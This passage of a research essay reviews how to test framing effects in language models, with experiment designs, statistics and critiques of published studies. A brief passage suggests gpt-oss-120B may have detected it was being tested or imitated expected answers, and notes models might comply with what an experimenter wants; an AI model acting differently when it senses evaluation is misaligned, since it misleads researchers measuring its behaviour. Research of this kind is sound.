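| Claus and Walch | "Exactly", in German | 51.9% | 34.6% | 17.3 |
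| DeKay | Standard | 76.2% | 52.5% | 23.7 |
| DeKay | Both halves stated | 75.0% | 65.1% | 9.9 |

Incomplete wording probably accounts for only part of the standard effect. DeKay could explain the remainder with a model in which people respond to the tone of the words even when the facts are the same. In that model, "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die".

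Some linguists think that "200" literally means at least 200, and that listeners infer the exact number because a speaker who knew of more survivors would have said so. Others think that number words have both senses. The wording of the disease problem, which describes the outcomes as exact scientific estimates, favours the exact reading, though Fisher notes that an estimate may still leave room for more survivors. Researchers testing language models can avoid the question by writing prompts that allow only one reading.

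### What the choice of wording gives away

Sher and McKenzie's objection applies even when the numbers are exact. In one of their experiments, people rolled a die with five black sides and one white, or the reverse, then described the result. When six rolls gave three blacks and three whites, 83 percent described the result in terms of black if black was the rare colour, but only 36 percent did if it was the common one. People tend to mention whatever is more frequent than they expected.

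A listener can use this to infer which colour is rare. Suppose they start out thinking black is equally likely to be the rare or the common colour. After hearing that the die came up black three times out of six, they should put the probability that black is rare at 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 0.70. If the speaker had reported three whites instead, that probability would be 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64) ≈ 0.21. The two reports are logically equivalent but justify different beliefs about the die.

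By the same reasoning, if a speaker quotes a treatment's mortality rate, a listener who doesn't know the treatment's usual results has some reason to think its mortality is high. Wording without numbers can have the same effect. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss the sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which leads some people to think that boys have more natural skill, apparently because it makes boys the standard of comparison.

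Sher and McKenzie say they don't know how much the wording of the disease problem reveals about the speaker's preference. In a preliminary experiment, they gave people the full outcomes, asked which programme they preferred, and had them describe both programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81 percent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. The wording of the sure option was therefore evidence of the speaker's preference. This result may not carry over to the standard problem, which uses a single frame for both options, because most people in the experiment described the gamble in terms of both saving and dying.

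In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six experiments with 1,211 people in total to test whether listeners use the information implied by a speaker's choice of wording. The framing effect was consistently smaller when the speaker was a competitor, whose hints would be less trustworthy. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the wording only sometimes reduced the effect.

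Language models learn from text whose writers chose their words for a reason, so they may pick up the same associations. A model could then recognise that two descriptions present the same option and still take one of them as a recommendation. Researchers can say in the prompt that a coin toss decided the wording, but Ghasemi and colleagues' results suggest that this might not fully prevent the inference, at least in people.

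### A vote in which some people may die

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models how they would vote if they were living people choosing between options A and B. In one version, here called the personal version, every living human must choose. You survive if you choose A, and you die if you choose B and less than 50 percent of people choose B. In the collective version, those who chose B die if more than 50 percent choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50 percent choose B.

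Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose option B in 70 of 1,640 answers to the personal version (4.3 percent) and 1,128 of 1,640 answers to the collective version (68.8 percent). Option B's share rose from 0 to 100 percent for the three Mistral models, but only from 25 to 35 percent for the three DeepSeek models.

Wang and Zhang describe the versions as logically equivalent. This table shows what happens to a voter in every case, using only what each version explicitly states.

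| Voter's choice | Share of people choosing B | Personal version | Collective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | More than half | Lives | Lives |
| A | Exactly half | Lives | Not stated |
| A | Less than half | Lives | Not stated |
| B | More than half | Not stated | Lives |
| B | Exactly half | Not stated | Not stated |
| B | Less than half | Dies | Dies |

Each version specifies whether voters live or die in only two of the six cases. The versions are consistent, but neither entails the other. The personal version doesn't imply that B voters live if B wins, and the collective version doesn't imply that A voters live if A wins. Wang and Zhang's table fills these gaps and lists everyone as surviving a tie, though the collective version covers only shares above 50 percent.

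If the reader assumes that the only deaths are the ones described, then under both versions a voter dies only by choosing B when fewer than half of people do, and a tie kills no one. This assumption is natural, and an exact tie among billions of voters would be extremely unlikely anyway. So it is reasonable to call the two versions equivalent as far as the voter's own survival goes, though this doesn't follow from logic alone.

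The claim of equivalence is weaker for everyone else's survival. A voter who cares only about staying alive should choose A under both versions, since A is always safe. The main reason to choose B is to help it reach half of the vote and so protect the other people who choose it. The collective version describes what happens to these people, but the personal version mentions only "you", so the reader has to work out that the same rule applies to everyone. Only the collective version mentions that everyone could survive, and a model might take this as a hint about what the questioner wants.

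The gap of 64.5 points is therefore strong evidence that wording changes how models vote, but weak evidence that they fail to recognise that both versions describe the same option. When the model reasoned first, the share of responses choosing B rose from 0.3 to 25.4 percent between versions. Among the other responses, it rose from 5.4 to 81.1 percent. Perhaps reasoning leads models to fill in the missing consequences. But the comparison doesn't hold the model fixed, so other differences between the models could also explain the smaller rise.

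A better pair would give every voter's fate in every case:

- Everyone who chooses A will live. Everyone who chooses B will live if at least half of all people choose B, and will die otherwise.
- If at least half of all people choose B, everyone will live. Otherwise, everyone who chooses B will die and everyone who chooses A will live.

These two descriptions agree in all six cases, including the tie, but the first begins with the safety of choosing A and the second begins with the chance that everyone lives.

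### How to build a test pair

Researchers should start with a table of consequences and write both descriptions from it. The table needs a row for every combination of choice and circumstance, and a column for everything the chooser might care about, including what happens to other people. Someone who hasn't seen the table can then try to rebuild it from each description alone. If they can't fill in a cell, the description has left out that information.

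The next step is to give exact numbers. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) does this with a $600 investment that has gone bad. Doing nothing loses all of it, and the sure option is described as either "keep exactly one-third ($200)" or "lose exactly two-thirds ($400)". Both descriptions should use the same kind of number. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* notes that framing effects on attitudes to risk can change when percentages replace absolute numbers.

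Extra background can make the numbers less clear. Fisher describes a version of the disease problem in which there is only enough medicine for 200 people. In a follow-up by Mandel, people given this version tended to read "200 will be saved" as at most 200 and "400 will die" as at least 400.

Each description should also state both halves of every outcome. This will probably shrink the framing effect, as it did in DeKay's experiment, so researchers will need more runs to detect it. If a model chooses the gamble about 30 percent of the time, a 10-point gap measured with 30 runs per wording has a standard error of about 12 points. With 200 runs per wording, the standard error is below 5 points.

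People and models can then check whether each description entails the other. Both directions matter because "exactly 200 people will be saved" entails "at least 200 people will be saved" but not the reverse. The people who check should not have just made the choice themselves, since the timing of the question may have affected Mandel's results. The model under test should not be one of the checkers, because dropping every pair it classifies as not equivalent would remove the failures researchers are looking for.

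The question should be whether one statement must be true if the other is, not whether the outcome is good. Claus gives the example of "It's good that 200 people survived" and "It's good that 400 people died", which seem to conflict even when the facts are the same.

The test needs near-miss pairs, which look like the equivalent pairs but differ in one fact. Without them, a model that labels every pair equivalent would get a perfect score.

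| First description | Second description | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 200 of the 600 will live and exactly 400 will die | Exactly 300 of the 600 will die and exactly 300 will live | The number of survivors |
| At least 200 of the 600 will live | At least 400 of the 600 will die | The range of possible survivors |
| 80 percent of patients are alive after five years | 20 percent of patients die within one year | The period |
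| B voters live if at least half of people choose B, and die otherwise | B voters live if more than half of people choose B, and die otherwise | The result of a tie |

The near misses should match the equivalent pairs in length and vocabulary, and should not all differ in the same way. If only the numbers changed, a model could pass by checking whether they add up to 600. Researchers should also confirm that human checkers notice the differences. According to Fisher, Mandel observed that Simmons and Nelson's participants seemed largely insensitive to whether a number was exact or a minimum.

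## Asking the model whether two options are the same

The most direct way to test whether a model treats two descriptions as one option is to show it both and ask. Deborah Frisch tried this with people in 1989, when psychologists still assumed their subjects would agree that the two versions of a framing problem were equivalent.

### Students who compared both versions

In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) gave 31 psychology students nine pairs of problems, ordered so that the two versions of each problem were kept apart. The students then saw both versions together and said whether "the two situations should be treated the same way or differently".

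In the disease problem, 65 percent of the students had responded differently to the two versions, but only 10 percent (three students) said that the versions called for different treatment. So at least 65 − 10 = 55 percent responded differently without endorsing the difference. The students had answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the sure programme) to 10 (definitely the gamble), and the average rose from 4.4 under the gain wording to 6.4 under the loss wording. A student could give a different rating and still prefer the same programme, so fewer than 65 percent may have switched programmes.

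The students took a different view of a problem about tennis elbow. In one version, you have paid $300 for six months at a tennis club when the injury starts, and in the other you have paid nothing. On average, the students estimated that they would play 10.2 times in the next six months if they had paid and 5.8 times if they hadn't. The fee is a sunk cost, meaning the player can't get it back, so under standard economic theory it shouldn't affect how often they play. But 77 percent of the students gave different estimates for the two versions, and 73 percent said the versions should be treated differently, so at least 50 percent did both (77 + 73 − 100).

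When someone responds differently to two versions of a problem, Frisch calls this a true framing effect if they agree, on comparing the versions, that they should respond to both the same way, and a pseudo framing effect if they defend the difference. In the tennis problem, the students disagreed with economists about what should matter rather than overlooking something.

Asking whether two descriptions should be treated the same is different from asking whether they present the same option. Someone might agree that playing ten more times would have the same consequences in both tennis problems, and still think that having paid is a reason to play. Agamemnon knows that both his descriptions fit one act, but he ranks it differently under each. Conversely, someone who wrongly thinks that more people die under the loss wording of the disease problem might say both versions should be treated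 the same, because they would take the gamble either way. Frisch found that most students thought their answers to the disease problem should have matched. They probably also recognised that the outcomes were the same, but she didn't ask them that.

### Consistent answers that still depend on the wording

In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) left people to notice the equivalence themselves. They gave 292 Princeton students both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between. The programmes were called A and B in one version and Omega and Gamma in the other, so the names wouldn't reveal which options matched. Seventy-two percent of the students chose the same option both times.

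In the version they saw first, 25 percent of students given the gain wording chose the gamble, compared with 57 percent of those given the loss wording. This 32-point gap is a reason not to conclude that the wording had little effect on most of them.

The wording must have had much less effect on the second answers. Three quarters of the inconsistent students, or 21 percent of all students, switched in the usual direction, and 7 percent switched the other way. The gap over both answers was therefore 21 − 7 = 14 points. If half the students saw each version first, 14 is the average of the gaps in the first and second answers, so the gap in the second answers was about −4 points, or close to zero. Apparently the wording influenced the students' first answers, and many students then stuck with their choice.

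Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were more consistent than other students (79 percent versus 65 percent), but the wording affected their first answers just as much. They were better at noticing that they had seen the problem before.

This complication is easier to avoid with a language model, because each wording can go into a new conversation, where the model has no earlier answer to match. If both wordings go into the same conversation, the model's first choice becomes part of the input for its second. The model may then be matching its earlier answer, so agreement between the two choices is weak evidence that it treats the wordings as the same option.

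### A protocol for models

Researchers could combine these designs into four conditions that use the same pairs of descriptions. The framing gap is how much more often the model picks the sure option under one wording than under the other.

| Condition | What the model sees | What to compare | What this isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate choices | One wording in each conversation | Choices under the two wordings | The framing gap |
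| Check in a fresh conversation | Both descriptions, with no choice to make | Answers for equivalent pairs and for near misses | Whether the model says that the descriptions present one option |
| Check just before the choice | Both descriptions and the check, then a choice in one wording | The framing gap here and after an unrelated question about the same two descriptions | The effect of considering the equivalence |
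| Stated equivalence | A sentence saying that the descriptions present one option, then a choice in one wording | The framing gap here and when the prompt gives the same facts without that claim | The effect of being told |

Published experiments already use the first condition. Zhang and colleagues sent each prompt separately and never showed a model the other versions, and Chandramouli and Gernand started a new conversation for every run.

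The second condition needs near misses because some models tend to answer yes. If a model answers yes for 95 percent of equivalent pairs and 15 percent of near misses, it can tell them apart. If it also answers yes for 90 percent of near misses, it can hardly distinguish them from equivalent pairs.

The third condition asks an unrelated question about the two descriptions, such as which is longer, because asking whether the options are the same also makes the model read both wordings. In Gold and List's theory, reading the second wording could change the choice by bringing the other principle to mind, without any consideration of whether the options are equivalent. If the gap shrinks by the same amount after either question, reading the two descriptions was enough to shrink it.

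Comparing framing gaps takes many runs. Each gap is a difference between two proportions, so comparing two gaps involves four proportions. If each proportion comes from *n* runs and choice probabilities are near one half, the standard error of the difference between the gaps is √(4 × 0.25/*n*) = 1/√*n*. This is about 18 percentage points with 30 runs per proportion and 5 with 400.

### How to word the check

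Researchers often ask a model whether one question is a good paraphrase of another. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) prompts the model to decide whether two questions have the same intent and meaning, with no change in constraints or sentiment, and whether they are interchangeable. This prompt suits ordinary paraphrases but not framing pairs, because framings such as "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" differ in sentiment. A model that follows the instructions carefully should therefore say that they are not equivalent.

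For framing pairs, the researcher could instead give the background facts and ask, "Could one of these descriptions be true of a programme while the other is false?" The researcher could then ask Frisch's question in a separate conversation, "Should someone choose the same way under both descriptions?" Answering no to both implies that the outcome is the same but that the description should affect the choice. If researchers asked only the second question, they might mistake a no for a failure to recognise that the two descriptions present the same option.

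### The trouble with stating the equivalence

In the fourth condition, the prompt might say, "Saving 200 of the 600 people and leaving 400 of them to die are the same outcome," so the model doesn't have to work this out. If it was reversing its choice because it hadn't recognized that the options were the same, the reversals should stop.

But it might stop for other reasons. People rarely say that two descriptions mean the same thing unless they want the listener to act on it. A model might take the sentence as a hint that its answer shouldn't depend on the wording, and pick whichever option seems easier to defend. The conversation contains no earlier choice for the model to match, which removes the simplest reason to be consistent, but the model can still guess what the experimenter wants.

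Researchers can measure this pressure by telling the model a true equivalence that is irrelevant to the choice, such as that 600 people is the same number as 50 dozen people. They can also tell it, falsely, that the two descriptions in a near-miss pair are the same. If its choices for those descriptions then converge as much as they do for a real pair, the model is probably complying with the statement and not using the facts.

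The statement also shows the model both wordings. Describing both halves of each outcome may shrink the gap by itself, as it did in DeKay's experiment, so the comparison prompt should include both halves too.

The prompt should not mention framing effects. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B almost always chose the sure option under both wordings when the prompt didn't name the effect, so it showed almost no framing effect. When the prompt named the effect, the model showed one, and it was larger in a new scenario than in the textbook one. The model may have been imitating how people are supposed to behave in such experiments, or it may have detected that it was being tested. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations, and it used only one scenario of each kind.

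A general reminder that wording shouldn't matter may not help much. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) tested models on logic problems and logically equivalent rewrites. The models' answers changed in 21.1 to 37.5 percent of cases, and putting the explicit rules in the prompt didn't fix the inconsistency. Stating that the two specific options are equivalent is safer, because a model can learn a rule and still fail to apply it.

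No study published by early December 2026 seems to have given the same model both an equivalence check and the framed choices. Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment with information cards comes closest. One card describes what each option saves and another describes what it loses, so a model that opens both reads both kinds of wording before it chooses. With no cards, Qwen3 235B picked the sure option 98 percent of the time under gain wording and 28 percent under loss wording. When it could open two cards, it did so 98 and 97 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini still had a gap of 66 points with four cards. But most of the cards' content favoured the sure option, and nobody asked the models whether the two wordings described the same outcome. Qwen3 may therefore have become more consistent for reasons unrelated to recognising that they do.

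### Letting the model write the second description

A model can fail an equivalence check because it reads one of the descriptions differently from the researchers. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, got around this by having the model supply the second description. They asked a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to paraphrase or translate a set of questions, then collected its answers to the originals and to its own rewrites. If *r*ᵢ is the answer to question *i* and *r*ᵢ* is the answer to the rewrite, consistency is

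C = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ*),

where *f* is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two matching wrong answers count as consistent.

The model sometimes changed its answer even when the question was identical, so Ohmer and colleagues also measured how often it gave the same answer when a question was repeated exactly. For questions about Olympic downhill medals, this baseline was 88.9 percent. The model's answers to the original questions matched its answers to its own English paraphrases only 61.5 percent of the time. For example, it named Brigitte Oertli as the women's bronze medallist of 1988 when asked the original question, but Karin Dedler when asked the paraphrase.

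Bad paraphrasing and translation explain little of the inconsistency. Native speakers judged that the rewritten question templates and instructions largely kept their meaning. Replacing the model's translations of the test material with reference translations made the model less consistent in six of seven cases.

They also examined whether the inconsistency came from understanding the task or from carrying it out. In one benchmark, the model has to say whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Consistency was 64.0 percent when the researchers paraphrased only the instructions and 86.7 percent when they paraphrased only the sentences. Researchers who test framing should therefore keep the wording of the request for a choice fixed and change only the options. Otherwise they may be measuring how the model understands the request.

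GPT-3.5 was more consistent when its original answer was correct than when it was wrong. It may have learned some correct answers separately in each form, without connecting the two. Similarly, a model could be consistent about framed options because it learned separately to pick the sure option under each wording.

Researchers could adapt the method to framing by giving a model the loss version of a problem and asking it to rewrite the outcomes in terms of survivors without changing them. They would check the rewrite, then use the two versions in separate conversations. If the model chose differently, it would be hard to attribute the difference to a disagreement over what the researchers' words meant. But the model could produce a correct rewrite by following familiar language patterns, so researchers should still give it the equivalence check.

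GPT-3.5 is now an old model. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when they answer the same question several times. Because the question was repeated exactly, that result is comparable to Ohmer and colleagues' baseline, not to their rewrites.

### What models say and how they bet

Even when a model's statements are accurate, it may not act on them. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely the events in open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus were. They then showed each model the market's probability for the same event and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. If a model's estimate is 70 percent and the market's is 50, the model should bet that the event will happen.

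No model, in any setting, bet on the side that matched its stated belief more than 79 percent of the time. The GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. Most of the models could bet correctly on artificial cases such as a fair coin, so they seem to have understood the task. Their bets were also fairly stable. When Pal and colleagues changed the rule for valuing winnings, each model still bet in the same direction roughly 85 to 90 percent of the time. The bets therefore weren't random, but the models didn't base them on the probabilities they had stated.

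The market's figure may have changed the models' estimates, particularly since the prompt described the market as fair. But a model that lowers its estimate from 70 percent to 60 after seeing a market price of 50 should still bet the same way. Only a model that fully adopted the market's figure would have no reason to prefer either side.

However, the more recent *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities models state in words are relatively good measures of belief, especially for highly capable models. The mismatch may therefore be smaller in current systems than in the ones Pal and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4o and some much smaller models.

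A model's statements can also reflect what guides its actions without being perfectly coherent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truthfully report beliefs that break the rules of probability. Similarly, a model might say that A is the same as B and B is the same as C, but deny that A is the same as C. At least one of these judgements would be wrong, but the model might still use all three when it chooses.

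### Why passing the check is not enough

A model might say that 200 saved and 400 dead are the same outcome, reject the near misses, and still reverse its choice. During the check, the model only has to compare two descriptions in the prompt, but when choosing it sees just one and would have to work out the other itself to use the equivalence. Researchers can test this step by showing only the loss wording and asking how many people will live. A model that answers 200 can do the subtraction when asked, but it may not do so when choosing.

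A model may also use different mechanisms to confirm a statement than to produce the fact. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes or no when asked whether a banana is yellow. They found two sets of attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. One set becomes active when the colour fits the banana and the other when it doesn't. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it does. When they weakened the internal signal for yellow and added one for red, the answer changed from yes to no.

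The same heads helped the model check sums. When it confirmed that 18 + 5 = 23, it seems to have used the fact that 18 and 23 are five apart. There was again no clear sign that it first computed the total.

The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Claude uses unconnected mechanisms to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm the statement that they are, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Kamath and colleagues think that checking an answer and computing one involve distinct mechanisms. However, they call their account of the attention heads involved preliminary, and distinct mechanisms can still share information.

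If equivalence checks work like the banana question, a model could confirm that "200 saved" matches "400 dead out of 600" without computing the number of survivors in a form it can use when choosing between options. A model may also pass the check because a textbook in its training data contained the answer. Unfamiliar scenarios with unusual numbers make this less likely.

A failed check is just as hard to interpret. A model might count survivors under both wordings when choosing between options, but still answer "different" because it interprets the question as being about tone.

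For better evidence, researchers could give a model several hundred pairs of equivalent options, some harder to recognise as equivalent than others, and test whether it reverses its choice more often on the pairs it fails to identify as the same. If it reverses on 60 percent of those pairs and 20 percent of the rest, failing to recognise the equivalence may contribute to the reversals. But complicated descriptions could cause both kinds of error, so researchers should compare pairs of similar difficulty.

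Researchers can also ask the model what its choice depended on. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, have models choose between profiles with graded attributes and compare the attribute a model says mattered most with its actual choices. If a model in a framing experiment says it cared only about the number of survivors, researchers could vary that number and the wording separately. If changing only the wording changes the choice, the model's account is wrong or incomplete, even if the model passed every equivalence check.

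## Rewording the options and measuring changed choices

A model can pass an equivalence check and still reverse its choice when the options are reframed, so researchers also need to test its choices. They reword the options, ask the model to choose again, and measure how much its choices change. This is difficult because a model's choice can change even when the framing stays the same.

### Flip rates and choice probabilities

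The flip rate is the share of test items on which the model's choice differs between two versions. If *y*ᵢ is the choice on the original version of item *i* and *y*ᵢ′ is the choice on the reworded version,

flip rate = (number of items where *y*ᵢ ≠ *y*ᵢ′) / (number of items).

The other measure is the difference in choice probability between the two wordings, which for the sure option is the framing gap.

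Random sampling can flip a model's choice even when the wording stays the same. Suppose a model picks the sure option with probability *p* = 0.8 under one wording and *q* = 0.6 under another, and researchers draw one answer from each. The answers differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = 0.32 + 0.12 = 44 percent. But two answers to the first wording would differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of the time, and two answers to the second would differ 48 percent of the time, an average of 40 percent. The change of wording therefore adds only 4 percentage points. In general it adds (*p* − *q*)², so the raw flip rate is a poor measure of the size of the effect.

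Taking the majority of several answers reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. If a model picks an option 70 percent of the time, two majority votes on the same prompt, each over ten answers with ties broken by a coin toss, will disagree about 18 percent of the time.

Some noise remains even at temperature 0. Zhang and colleagues gave three models 32 of their advice scenarios and ran every prompt three times. Recommendations differed in 7.1 percent of comparisons between repeats of the same prompt and in 34.3 percent of comparisons between gain and loss prompts. About a fifth of the apparent framing effect was therefore noise.

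The flip rate and the probability difference can each miss an effect. If a framing pushes a model towards the sure option on half of the items and away from it on the rest, the average probability difference may be zero while the flip rate is high. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) found the opposite when it tested a decision model called Jev. In one version of a choice between a sure option and a risky one, Jev chose the sure option in all 1,000 runs, so its flip rate was zero. But loss wording lowered the probability Jev returned for the risky option by 14.2 points when the sure option came first and by 7.1 points when the risky option came first. Loss wording usually makes people more likely to choose the risky option.

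### Framing compared with ordinary rewording

A model may also change its choice because the wording changed, even if the framing did not. Researchers can measure this with a paraphrase baseline, which is how often choices change when an option is reworded but keeps its framing. For example, "the programme will save 200 people" still describes the outcome as a gain. The baseline already includes sampling noise, so researchers who subtract the baseline from the flip rate shouldn't subtract the noise again.

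Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, made this comparison with a benchmark called FRAGILE. It contains 24,070 scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles, each with two options. They reframed the scenarios in three ways:

- Value-tinted narration retells the scenario so that a value such as security or care for others stands out, without naming the value.
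- Temporal slicing describes one option by its short-term consequences and the other by its long-term ones.
- Narrative vividness turns an option into an action scene, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

The experiment used three small open models. A model's choice on each prompt was the majority of its ten answers. The table gives the flip rate under each framing, followed by the flip rate under paraphrase.

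| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Framing minus paraphrase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% | 21.9, 14.9, 25.7 |
| Temporal slicing | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% | 6.9, 7.1, 18.1 |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% | −1.1, −2.7, 0.0 |

Hwang and colleagues highlight an average flip rate of 28.6 percent, which is Llama's overall figure. Mistral's is 21.9 percent and Qwen's is 32.3 percent. None of these figures subtracts the baseline, and subtracting it makes a large difference. For example, vivid wording changed Llama's choice in 17.4 percent of cases, but paraphrases changed it slightly more often.

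Even after subtraction, the figures probably overstate the effect of framing. Hwang and colleagues first recorded which option a model preferred, then wrote the framing to favour the other one. Their paraphrases were not written to favour either option. Suppose a model picks an option 55 percent of the time and any rewording moves this by 10 points. A rewording that favours the other option will always lower the figure to 45 percent and change the majority choice, given enough samples. A paraphrase is as likely to raise the figure as lower it, so it will change the majority choice only half the time. The flip rates would differ even though both kinds of rewording have equally strong effects. A fairer test would also frame the scenario in favour of the model's original choice and report how far the probability moves each way.

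### Whether the rewrites keep the facts

In FRAGILE, value-tinted narration had the largest effect, and its rewrites were also the least faithful. A language model scored every rewrite from 1 to 5 for keeping the facts. Value-tinted narration averaged 4.44, compared with 4.95 for temporal slicing and 4.92 for vividness. A score of 3 was enough to pass, and the scoring guide allowed a 3 for rewrites that added or removed one or two peripheral details.

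Some changes were central to the choice. In one scenario, sacrificing a child could prevent a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization". In the value-tinted version, the disaster is "certain and absolute" and the sacrifice is the only way to stop it. Hwang and colleagues give this as an example of a rewrite with a perfect score. A model that accepts the sacrifice only in the second version may simply be responding to the greater danger and the lack of an alternative.

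The temporal rewrites have a similar problem. In the original, one option funds a community's "immediate needs", such as food and shelter. The long-term version funds its "enduring needs" instead. This changes when people get food, which is a consequence of the option. FRAGILE therefore shows that these models are sensitive to how someone tells a story, but its flips are weak evidence that they fail to recognise the same option under two descriptions.

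### Reading the choice at each layer

Hwang and colleagues also tried to find where in the model the framing takes effect. They measured how far the answer probabilities moved between versions and called this representational sensitivity. But the measure uses only the model's output, so it gives no information about hidden states beyond what is in the choice probabilities.

Their second method, the logit lens, does use hidden states. A model scores the possible next tokens by multiplying its last layer's hidden state by a matrix *W*. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a hidden state *h* from an earlier layer:

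ℓ = *W·h*.

The result approximates what the model would answer if the remaining layers did nothing. At each layer, Hwang and colleagues subtracted the other option's score from that of the model's original choice, then calculated how much the framing changed this margin. If the margin is 2 for the original version and −1 for the framed one, the change is −3.

Hwang and colleagues then compared items on which the model changed its choice with items on which it didn't. The two groups looked alike through most of the layers and separated sharply in the last few, although value-laden narration produced small differences earlier. They conclude that framing takes effect in the late layers, near the point of decision.

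The evidence for this is weak. The model uses the last layer's scores to pick its answer, so the flipped items have to look different there. Earlier layers may already encode the effect of the framing in a form that *W* can't decode, because training fits *W* only to the last layer.

The logit lens also shows which words score highest for a given hidden state. Vivid framing made "tie" more prominent in Llama. Hwang and colleagues interpret this as ambivalence, but their prompt listed "tie" as an allowed answer. Temporal framing made "immediate" and "instantly" more prominent in Mistral, which may just echo the urgent words in the rewritten options.

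### Letting the model read more before it chooses

The information-card study by Chandramouli and Gernand comes closer to the disease problem, because its pairs describe the same stated quantities as gains or losses. It covers 11,519 choices by six models. In the original four scenarios, the outbreak and reserve fund scenarios were always worded as gains, and the storm and wildfire scenarios were always worded as losses. Comparing the two groups would mix the effect of wording with the effect of topic, so they also wrote a mirrored version of each scenario with gains and losses swapped.

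In some runs the model saw only the scenario. In the others it also saw the titles of seven cards, such as "Benefits" and "Worst case", and named up to two, three or four to read. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
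| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

In 17 of the 18 conditions with cards, the gap was smaller than the same model's gap without them. Giving the outcomes in both wordings may have helped the models recognize that both describe the same option.

But most of the cards' content favours the safe option, for instance because the gamble takes longer or has more side effects. Under gain wording, the models already chose the safe option 83 to 100 percent of the time, so that figure could rise little. Making the safe option more attractive will therefore mostly affect choices under loss wording, which will shrink the gap between the two wordings.

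In a simple model of choice, this could happen with no change in sensitivity to wording. Let *s* be the strength of the preference for the safe option, and let the probability of choosing it be 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)). Suppose *s* is 3 under gain wording and −0.5 under loss wording, and the cards add 3 to both.

| | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points | Difference in *s* |
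|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without cards | 95% | 38% | 57 | 3.5 |
| With cards | 99.8% | 92% | 7 | 3.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash may have behaved like this. With all versions of the scenarios pooled, its gap fell from 30 points without cards to 8 points with four cards. But Chandramouli and Gernand estimated the effect of loss wording, on the scale of *s*, at −2.1 in both conditions.

The prompt format also changed, because models without cards answered immediately while the others first had to pick cards. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest repeating the test with cards balanced between the options. Cards that only restate the outcomes would be an even better test of whether models recognize the options as the same, because they would add no new reasons to prefer either one.

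Paraphrasing the original scenarios without changing their framing also affected the results. In Chandramouli and Gernand's tests, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points between versions, depending on the model. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak topic, and the gap was at most 3 points when that topic was excluded. These two models may be imitating textbook answers, as gpt-oss-120B may have done in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. When the prompt named the framing effect, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option 99.4 percent of the time under gain wording and 37.5 percent under loss wording.

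### Reasoning before the choice

If a model worked out before choosing that 400 deaths out of 600 leave 200 survivors, the wording should affect its choice less. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models are insensitive to framing, which seems to support this. They also compared open models from the same families and found that those trained in mathematical reasoning chose much more like someone maximising the expected payoff.

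However, their loss versions turn winnings into losses, so the experiment tests a different skill. The gain version of one of their three pairs offers an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The gamble's expected value is 4,000 in the gain version and −4,000 in the loss version, so a model that calculates correctly should choose the gamble in the gain version and the certain loss in the loss version.

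Ge and colleagues score frame consistency as

1 − average of |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|,

where *p* is the share of runs in which the model picks a particular gamble. The model that calculates correctly has *p*(gain) = 1 and *p*(loss) = 0, which gives a perfect score of 1. But someone who takes the certain win and gambles on the loss, as prospect theory predicts, has *p*(gain) = 0 and *p*(loss) = 1, which also gives a score of 1. This may be part of the reason why people in the study seemed less sensitive to framing than the conversational models.

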